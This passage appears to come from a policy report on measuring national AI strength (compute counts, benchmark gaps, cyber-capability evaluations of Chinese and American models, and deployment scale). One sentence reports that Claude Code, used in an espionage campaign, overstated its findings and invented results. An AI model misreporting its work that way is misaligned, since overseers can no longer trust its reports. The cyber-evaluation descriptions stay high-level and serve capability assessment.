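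Comparing each country's top five developers assumes that compute matters when a leading developer has it, and that chips scattered among hospitals, universities and small firms add little. That is reasonable if the concern is who can train the best model. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* similarly argues that AI prowess depends on how much compute is in a single project, and that China could catch up by concentrating its chips better than the United States does. An average can hide this concentration. If one Chinese developer had 400,000 B300 equivalents and the other four had 62,500 each, the average would still be 130,000, but the average American developer would have only about 3.4 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one.

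Pilz and Khan's ratio of American to Chinese computing power is 11 to 1 if one counts all the chips located in each country. Counting by location assumes that a government controls what is on its soil, which is most nearly true in a crisis, when it can commandeer a data centre or cut off foreign renters. The ratio drops to 8.1 to 1 if one counts by who uses the chips, largely because Chinese companies rent computers abroad. If the American total is the same in both counts, China would be using over a third more computing power than it has at home. Counting by user assumes that the rental contracts will be honoured.

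The ratio between the two top fives falls to 6.2 to 1 when measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor. A language model has to fetch its weights from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer, and the processor is often idle until they arrive. Bandwidth therefore tends to limit inference, while the number of operations tends to limit training. China does better on bandwidth partly because of the chips it was able to buy. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, has less than a twenty-fourth of the B300's processing performance by the Institute for Progress's figures, but half its memory bandwidth.

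A count of production gives a far larger gap. The Hudson Institute relays an estimate, also from the Institute for Progress, that the United States will produce 6.89 million B300 equivalents in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. The ratio is between 43 and 111 to 1, though factories in Taiwan make many of the chips counted as American. Production figures show what would happen if imports stopped and countries had to rely on new domestic supply, but they are a poor measure of the present gap because China already has a stock of foreign chips.

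Other recent figures fall within Pilz and Khan's range. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Dan Wang also gives a ratio of about 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses a ratio of 9 to 1 to argue that the United States has room to slow down. The agreement is reassuring, though these estimates probably share much of their underlying data.

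Which compute counts toward a sufficiency standard depends on whose it is and which function it is needed for. A government testing whether it can survive a cut-off should count only the chips within its borders, because it would lose rented foreign capacity. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes a simple measure of this: the compute a nation controls itself divided by all the compute it uses. Many countries would score low. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that the European Union had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and that Italy, Australia and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips.

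When the same government estimates what a rival could do to it, it should count by user and assume the rival's computing power is at the high end of the range. If the American average is right and the true ratio is 6 to 1, a leading Chinese developer has about 228,000 B300 equivalents. Cautious planners should give the attackers in their exercises that much, even though the best estimate is 130,000.

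All these numbers also go out of date quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If a country bought no chips for a year, its share would fall to less than a third of what it had been. The country would fail a standard written as a share, but under a standard based on protective functions the drop would matter only if the new chips elsewhere made some attack harder to withstand.

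### Effective compute

Two countries with the same number of B300 equivalents can get very different amounts of useful AI out of them. *Effective compute* adjusts for this. It is a product of four factors:

effective compute = chips × throughput per chip × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency

The first two factors give the B300 equivalents. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips wait for data, break down or stand idle between jobs. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability the software gets out of each operation, relative to a reference method. A developer that needs half as many operations as before to train an equally good model has doubled its algorithmic efficiency.

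With invented figures, a country with an eighth of the hardware can draw level:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Throughput per chip (B300 = 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% |
| Algorithmic efficiency (A = 1) | 1 | 6 |
| Effective compute | 300,000 | 300,000 |

Country A has a million B300 equivalents and Country B has 125,000. B makes up the difference with slightly better-run data centres and much better algorithms.

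Whether a sixfold advantage in algorithms is plausible depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, an improvement of about 2.7 times a year (95 percent interval 1.8 to 6.3). Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests was falling, removed the part due to cheaper hardware (about 1.3 times a year), and attributed about 3 times a year to algorithms. The two results agree well, given that the first concerns training models and the second concerns running them.

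*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites a much wider range, from 3 to 60 times a year. At 3 times a year, Country B's methods would have to be about 20 months ahead of Country A's to give it a sixfold advantage. At 60 times a year, they would have to be about five months ahead.

Part of the spread comes from definitions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between needing less compute for the same capability and getting more capability from the same compute, and only the first gives a multiplier that fits the formula. The scale of the experiment also matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the 22,000-fold gain over ten years implied by Ho and colleagues with what similar innovations achieve in very small models. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain might be only twentyfold,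 less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over a decade. An H100 performs 10¹⁶ operations in about ten seconds, so no country is confined to that scale. But the result means that the fourth factor is not independent of the others. A method may save much less compute in a small training run than its effect in a huge one would suggest, so multiplying the factors as if they were independent can overstate what a country with few chips gains from it.

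Algorithmic advantages are also hard to keep. If A's developers read B's papers or examine its open-weight models and adopt the same methods, A's effective compute also rises sixfold, and the difference in hardware matters again. A lead in chips lasts longer because chips are harder to copy than methods. This may be why Clancy and Naugle, who measure national power in AI partly by total operations per second, leave efficiency gains out of their model. That makes the measure simpler to calculate, but a drafter who used it to judge a threat would miss the factor that can change fastest.

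### The battleship precedent

Governments have tried before to express military strength as a quantity of hardware. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race in battleships. They used the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) as a proxy for naval strength. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of roughly 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. They also had to invent a common unit, "standard displacement", which was the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Leaving these out meant that the extra fuel and water navies needed to cross oceans did not count towards their limits.

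The treaty stopped the race in battleships, and the signatories scrapped many ships. But it limited only the size of each cruiser, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and not how many a navy could have. Cruisers built to that limit soon became standard, and the navies competed in those instead. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to close the gap and failed. Britain argued from sufficiency, saying that it needed 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes whatever anyone else had, while the United States wanted parity at a lower total. They found no number that satisfied both. The London Naval Treaty capped total cruiser tonnage in 1930, eight years after the first agreement.

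How much security the ratio gave a country depended on geography. Japanese naval planners believed they needed 70 percent of American strength to defend their home waters, because an attacker crossing the Pacific would need a large margin. Japan settled for 60 percent, and in return the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications in the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. The same American fleet was less dangerous to Japan without new fortified bases nearby.

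American export controls have limited chips in a similar way since 2022, though China never agreed to the limits. The controls restrict one countable quantity, and Chinese developers have put more effort into things that quantity does not measure.

Renting is the most direct substitute. A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre without importing them. When Epoch AI published its estimate of smuggling in April 2026, American rules generally permitted this, subject to end-use restrictions and checks against sanctions lists. Renting has since become more restricted. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's partners now face a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300s has risen to $2.8 million.

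Efficiency is the second substitute. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the analyst Brendan Burke describes how Chinese developers, short of chips, reduced the computation needed for "attention", the step in which a language model compares each piece of a text with the others. Burke says their algorithms made these calculations simpler by an order of magnitude. The reduction for a whole model is smaller, because attention is only part of the computation, but it grows with the length of the text.

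A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of buying subscriptions to American models in bulk and using the answers as training data. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless". If the agencies are right, distillation makes a compute count more misleading than renting does, because American data centres did much of the compute-intensive work. The agencies also allege that distillation allowed DeepSeek to understate its model's training cost, which it gave as $5.6 million.

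According to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, the US government and American AI developers moved in November 2026 to block smuggling, foreign rental and distillation simultaneously. They may partly succeed, as the London treaty did with cruisers, but border controls cannot stop rivals from making their algorithms more efficient. Anyone who writes a standard in terms of compute should expect rivals to improve whatever it leaves out, and should list those factors beside the compute figure.

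### A ceiling on potential

For a given set of methods, a country's compute limits how much AI it can train and run, so even a rough estimate of a rival's compute is useful. If a country's hospitals and power grid hold out in an exercise against attackers with the best known algorithms and all the compute the rival could plausibly use, the country does not need to know how the rival divides its chips. The estimate has to be generous, and the country has to repeat it as methods improve.

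A country's total compute is better evidence of how many AI workers it could put to work than of how good they would be. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), export controls are less able to affect individual training runs than an entire ecosystem. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute may still concentrate enough of it to train an excellent model, but then lack the chips to run that model for everyone who could use it.

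For the biological function, national totals are almost useless to a planner because the attacker may be a small group. The relevant measure is the smallest amount of compute that would be dangerous, and that amount is falling. Suppose a harmful capability takes 10,000 chips today. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it will take about 1,100 chips in two years and just over 120 in four. If they improve sixtyfold a year, it will take three chips in two years. *The Closing Window* warns that controls based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough.

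A country's own compute is an even worse guide to whether it is safe. It may have a million B300 equivalents but use most of them to serve advertisements, while its water companies have no software that could use them. The number of chips becomes relevant after the country's defenders lose a simulated attack. If they ran out of computing power halfway through, the country has a shortage and can work out how large it is. More chips would not have helped if the defenders lost while the ones they had stood idle.

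## Measuring how good a country's best models are

In the exercises for the protective functions, the attackers have the best AI a rival could have, so someone has to establish how good that AI is. In October 2026, the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind the best American ones, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Five weeks later, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency that American developers were six to nine months ahead. These claims can both be true, because the first compares test scores and the second compares dates. But a planner could not learn from either of them which attacks a Chinese model can carry out.

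### What a score measures

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions, such as 55 problems from a mathematics competition. Others test whether a model can repair real software or break into it. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model completes.

A three-point gap between two models' scores is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks were in the test. Suppose one model solves 90 tasks out of 100, and another solves all but three of the same ones. If the examiners delete 80 easy tasks that both models solve, the scores become 50 and 35 percent, and the gap grows to 15 points though neither model has changed. The importance of the gap also depends on what the three tasks were. If they were quiz questions, the gap hardly affects anyone's security, but if they were the only tasks that involved taking over a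 computer, the first model can do something dangerous that the second cannot.

*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in test design. A test whose questions are similarly difficult separates models close to that level very well but hardly separates others. Varying the difficulty widely covers a larger range of models but leaves few questions at any one level, so the results are noisy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* adds that developers often design benchmarks without formally checking that they measure what they are supposed to measure.

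### Where the two verdicts come from

China Daily took its 3 percent figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. The same analysts had put the gap between China and the US at 15 percent earlier in the year and at 9 percent in May. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports their June estimate of 6 percent. The drop to 3 percent followed the release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model in September.

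Neither article explains how the analysts calculate the percentage. It could be a difference between two scores or a ratio of them, on one test or several. ChinaTechNews mentions that Chinese models took two places in the global ranking of LiveBench, a public set of tests, so the percentage may be based on LiveBench scores. China Daily also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed". Two months later, Bloomberg Intelligence still put the gap at 9 percent. Under a standard of "within 5 percent of the leader", China would have passed that spring by the AI Index's figure and failed by Bloomberg Intelligence's.

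Wang gives no source or method for the estimate of six to nine months, but two measurements support it. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months, but he also gave no method.

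### Putting many tests on one scale

Since single tests are so hard to compare, analysts combine them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks and uses *item response theory*, which psychologists developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The theory treats each model as a student with an unknown ability and each benchmark as an exam with an unknown difficulty. The formula, from Epoch AI, is:

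expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope, α, determines how fast the score rises as capability passes difficulty.

Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. The top half of the table gives Epoch AI's figures, and the bottom half gives the formula's results for two much stronger models.

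| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model with capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| **Gap** | **20 points** | **47 points** |
| Model with capability 170 | 88% | 99.4% |
| Model with capability 180 | 94% | 99.9% |
| **Gap** | **6 points** | **0.5 points** |

Each pair of models is ten units of capability apart. The gap in their scores runs from 47 points to half a point.

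Nobody knows the capabilities and difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the published scores at once. Models that have taken several tests link those tests. Suppose model X scores 80 percent on one test and 30 percent on a second, which is evidently harder. If model Y has taken only the second test and scored 50 percent, Y is more capable than X and would probably score above 80 percent on the first.

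The result is a consistent ranking, but Epoch AI warns that the scale is arbitrary. It sets two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150, so percentage differences between scores are meaningless. In July 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, and Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3, which is 3 percent lower. Had Epoch AI set its two reference models at 30 and 50, the scores would have been 62.5 and 57.3, and the gap would have been 8 percent.

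CAISI's version of the method makes score differences easier to interpret. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored that model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, and about once in eight attempts on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves once in a hundred.

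Those odds are still an average over five subjects, from mathematics to hacking, which CAISI weighted equally. Using a single number means assuming that a model which is better at one kind of task is better at the rest. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries measuring four separate skills instead, because the scores do not all fit on one scale. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. This is a serious limitation for a security standard, since a model built only to find submarines would score very low.

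### Reading a lag off two curves

To express the gap in months, an analyst plots each country's best score so far against release date. The *lag in months* is the time between a Chinese model's release and the earlier date when the American curve reached the same score.

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 with an ECI of 157.3. No American model has exactly that score in Epoch AI's published data. GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scored 156.2, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 158.6. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to measure the lag when there is no exact match. Measuring from the next American model above makes the lag too short (4.4 months here), and measuring from the one below makes it too long (5.3 months). The third way, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit smooth lines to the data and compare those.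 A straight line between the two American models gives a lag of 4.9 months.

The uncertainty in the score matters more than the choice of method. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The model would lag the next American model above it by about seven months at the bottom of that range and just under three at the top. A reported drop in China's lag from six months to five would therefore be well within the measurement uncertainty.

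The lag also depends on which model is used to represent the country. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. On Epoch AI's scale, that model was eight and a half months behind, close to CAISI's estimate. But Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, was only five months behind by the same method. The difference between their scores is small enough to be due to chance, yet choosing Kimi K2.6 shortens the national lag by more than three months.

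A country's best models can trail the leader's by fewer months than before and still be further behind in capability, because the leader's models may be improving faster. According to Epoch AI, the best models gained 14 ECI points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Models without this ability had gained 6 points a year. A country that cut its lag from eight months to five as the pace rose from 6 points a year to 14 would go from 4 points behind to nearly 6.

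The follower's lag in months may also grow if AI speeds up AI research. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* raises this possibility because American companies already use their models to develop the next ones. DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 three to six months behind, but that comparison used models already on sale.

The same difference in points may matter more at one level than at another. If neither country's best model can break into a power company, a six-point difference between them hardly matters to the company. A year later, when both models score higher, the same six points may separate a model that can break in from one that cannot.

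### The hacking skills of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of how well the model could attack computers.

One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who starts with a foothold in the network has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven of ten. With only ten runs, one success would not be surprising whether the true success rate were 2 percent or 30 percent.

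A success rate of one in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each run has an independent 10 percent chance, ten runs have a 65 percent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single run by the best American models. But a real company might notice the failed attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access.

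The other test, ExploitBench, covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can for each flaw, with partial credit for intermediate stages such as crashing the program. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which attackers can run whatever they like on the target's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20. This count is the relevant measure for a planner who wants to know whether a model can take over a browser. The percentage scores include partial credit, which makes Kimi K3 look closer to that ability than it was.

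The evaluators switched off the American models' external safeguards. That is the right choice for estimating what a government could do with its own companies' models, but it overstates what a criminal could do with an ordinary subscription. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The evaluators also ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted.

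The lag in hacking was short, even though these scores differ widely. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, estimates that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The new estimate is based on two models, both Chinese. The large difference in scores is consistent with a short lag because American models made an unusually big jump in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the Chinese models had not yet made the same jump.

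The four-to-seven-month gap comes from two kinds of task. On 70 short exercises that each test one skill, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models four months older. On the long task "The Last Ones", it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls halfway lacks a hacking skill or loses track of what it is doing during a long task. It believes its setup slightly underrates open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

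By December, AISI had tested models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model did about as well on them as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June, though neither completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that Chinese models' lag behind American ones has broadly held, while the level of skill available to anyone with enough chips has risen. A hospital has to withstand attacks at that higher level whether or not the lag has shrunk.

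Moonshot deliberately weakened this model's hacking abilities before release (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). A model can therefore trail on one task because the company chose to limit it, rather than because the company couldn't do better, and a government could presumably ask for a version without those limits. If the limits lowered the model's results in AISI's tests, Moonshot could have matched Mythos 5 even sooner.

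*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the same model did even better on a general index, passing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A planner who relied on that index would have seen a Chinese model ahead of a recent American flagship, while one who used AISI's networks would have seen it level with an American model four months older.

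### Signs that a measured gap is wrong

The differences between tasks are easiest to see when one agency gives the same models many tests. The scores below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The middle column shows the better score from two American models on general release, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Task (benchmark) | GLM-5.2 | Best US model on general release | Mythos Preview (restricted) |
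|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks on a browser (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

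The mathematics test is *saturated*, meaning that the models answer almost every question correctly. Their scores are bunched near 100, and the ranking becomes unreliable. On a different mathematics test in the same report, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 and the far stronger Mythos Preview scored 95.0, a difference within the margin of error. An average that includes several saturated tests will show a small gap between models even if they differ widely in other abilities. Epoch AI partly guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent.

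Scores also depend on the *setup*, which includes the instructions a model receives, the tools around it and the amount of text it may produce. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, the software-repair test in the table, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and the agency thinks this is probably because of differences in all three. Instructions alone can change scores by more than the 3 percent gap that China Daily reported between two countries. On the mathematics questions, CAISI used wording supplied by Z.ai because scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

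An agency's figures can also change between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later. A comparison is suspect if its publisher doesn't describe the test setup or if one side's engineers tuned that setup. Identical setups are fair for ranking models, but a planner estimating a threat should use the best setup anyone has found for the rival's model, because a competent attacker would do the same.

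Developers can also choose tests that flatter their models. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, it matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI committed to its own list of benchmarks before seeing any results, and there the model matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. Part of the difference came from tests with unpublished questions. A model may have learned the answers to public questions from its training data, so one that does much better on public tests than on private ones is probably weaker than its public scores suggest. CAISI is an American agency and has an interest in finding an American lead, but Epoch AI's index puts V4 Pro almost the same distance behind.

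Unreleased models can make any of these estimates wrong. CAISI's eight-month estimate compares only publicly available models. In the table, GLM-5.2 scores 19 points below the best generally available American model at attacking a browser, but 36 points below Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected users. Even Mythos 5, which AISI used for comparison in December, was not Anthropic's most capable model.

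Release dates give an accurate lag only if developers in both countries hold their models back for equally long. If American companies test a finished model for five months before release and Chinese companies for one, the true lag is four months longer than the curves show. A government can ask its own companies about their unreleased models but has to guess at a rival's, so it should treat the rival's best public model as the least the rival has. It can roughly correct for this by adding the progress expected during a plausible delay. At 14 ECI points a year, a rival that may be holding models back for six months could be 7 points ahead of what its public models indicate.

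A small gap is harder to interpret if the trailing model was trained on a rival's outputs, a practice called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than its general scores would imply. That is plausible, because American models often refuse to write attacks, and a model trained on those refusals doesn't learn from them how to write an attack. But the pattern would be the same if the company cared less about hacking. In testimony to Congress that Brookings published in April, Kyle Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese laboratories' published research shows real innovation of their own.

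How a rival trained its model doesn't matter for the exercises, because a copied skill does as much damage as an original one. But it does matter when a country judges its own position. If the country's best model was trained largely on answers from a foreign company's model, the country will probably fall further behind once that company blocks its access. A small lag today is therefore poor evidence that it would pass the test for a cut-off.

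## Measuring how much AI a country can run and use

An excellent model gives a country little protection unless the country can run enough copies of it and its institutions use them. *Deployment scale* covers both conditions. An analyst can calculate how many copies the country can run by counting its chips, but has to observe how widely hospitals, ministries and army units use them.

### How many copies can run at once

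A language model reads and writes *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three quarters of a word. The number of copies a country can run at one time is:

copies = inference chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per working copy

A copy here means one stream of work, such as an agent repairing one program. A group of chips stores the model's weights once and uses them to run many streams.

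Most of the numbers come from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimates how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model. In theory, a rack of 72 GB200 chips could generate more than 600,000 tokens a second. After comparing its formula with 111 real test runs, Epoch AI lowered the figure to 400,000, or about 5,600 per chip. It assumes users want at least 35 tokens a second, so one chip can run about 160 copies of the model at that speed.

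That calculation is for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Agents often process far more input. A model has to process the whole input before it starts writing, then use stored data about that input to produce each new token, so longer inputs take more chip time. The table applies Epoch AI's totals to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

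| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all chips | Tokens written per second, per chip | Copies per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (general use) | 20 billion | 5,900 | 168 |
| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 1,800 | 50 |
| 128,000 (long agent session) | 500 million | 150 | 4 |

The five Chinese developers with the most compute average about 130,000 B300 equivalents each. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI uses about 44 percent of its compute for inference. A Chinese developer with the average amount of compute that did the same would have about 57,000 B300 equivalents for running models, enough to run 9.6 million copies on general requests, 2.9 million as coding agents, or 240,000 in long sessions. The top five American developers could run about ten times as many copies on average. These estimates treat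 each B300 equivalent as an average chip from the table, which probably understates the Chinese figures, because Chinese chips compare better on memory bandwidth than on operations.

The number of copies also depends on how fast each one runs. An agent working overnight, with nobody waiting for it, could run at half the speed, and the same chips could run twice as many copies while doing the same total work. A standard should therefore specify the total work required, in tokens per day, along with the model and input length.

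Many of these chips would already be in use when an emergency began. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run a given model is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand are growing about tenfold. Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. A government could free chips by halting training, which would more than double the capacity to run models at a developer that divides its compute as OpenAI does. To free more, the government would have to decide which users to disconnect.

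### Why a copy is not a worker

Having 240,000 copies is not necessarily equivalent to having 240,000 extra staff. Epoch AI tried to convert OpenAI's output into a number of workers, starting from an estimate that OpenAI was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day in the autumn of 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which makes OpenAI's output equivalent to that of 80 million workers. But on one set of software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, the same output is equivalent to the work of between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it covers only tasks that AI can already do.

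The software tasks also give a rough rate of work for one copy. Running nonstop at 35 tokens a second, a copy writes about 3 million tokens a day, which on similar tasks amounts to between 0.4 and 3.8 human working days.

The number of copies of one model needed to match one copy of another depends on the task. On the simulated company network, ten copies of Kimi K3 achieve about as much as one copy of a top American model, if nobody notices the failed attempts. In the browser tests, where Kimi K3 never gained full control, running more copies might not have helped at all.

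Copies of a model also need people to check their work. In the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, the model overstated its findings and invented results, so the hackers had to verify its work, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. If a country has a million copies but only a few thousand people who can tell good output from bad, the shortage of checkers will limit how much of the work it can trust.

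### Who actually uses it

Countries rank very differently on AI adoption than on chip counts. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 ranks the United States 24th for AI adoption, at 28 percent, compared with 61 percent in Singapore and 54 percent in the United Arab Emirates. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports these figures without saying what counts as adoption. If asking a chatbot one question a month counts, a country could score 61 percent even if its power companies used no AI. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, caution that signals of national demand such as adoption and investment are comparable only when the sources use the same definitions and cover the same periods.

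The share of people who use AI also doesn't measure how much each person uses it. Meta's 85,000 employees processed 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to roughly a million written tokens per employee per day. A country with a few hundred such companies could do more work with AI than one where most adults use it occasionally.

Surveys of firms come closer to measuring use at work. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the survey found China strong in AI for the physical world, which includes robotics and manufacturing. But surveys of firms provide little evidence about whether hospitals or army units could use AI in an emergency.

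The most useful figures for a security standard give the share of a particular task that institutions do with AI. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from Britain's technology ministry, states that AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, or 2.4 million scans. This figure is for a specific task and institution, and an examiner could check it.

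But high adoption can also make a country less secure. If a foreign government could withdraw the model behind the X-ray software, each additional hospital that adopted the software would make the cut-off test harder to pass. An adoption figure should therefore come with the share of use that would continue after a cut-off.

For armed forces, the public evidence consists mostly of programmes and expert judgement. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec, quoted in The Cipher Brief, says that American forces already use AI for intelligence and planning, largely through companies such as Palantir, but that the tactical level is harder. Most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build OpenAI's models into weapons or field equipment. In March 2026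 the US Army announced a project to develop AI that keeps working without reliable communications, but the project is still at an early stage. An examiner would therefore learn more by cutting a unit's connection during an exercise and recording which tasks it could still do than by counting soldiers with access to a chatbot.

### Does a lead of months matter to an army?

The Cipher Brief argues that the American lead in models is "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Even the six-to-nine-month lead reported in Freedom Frequency is short by comparison.

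Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that deploying a prototype takes time because it needs clean data and a secure place to run. Someone also has to decide who may use it and who answers for its mistakes, and engineers have to connect it to older systems not designed for it. Estes adds that once models are good enough, the advantage moves to whoever deploys them faster.

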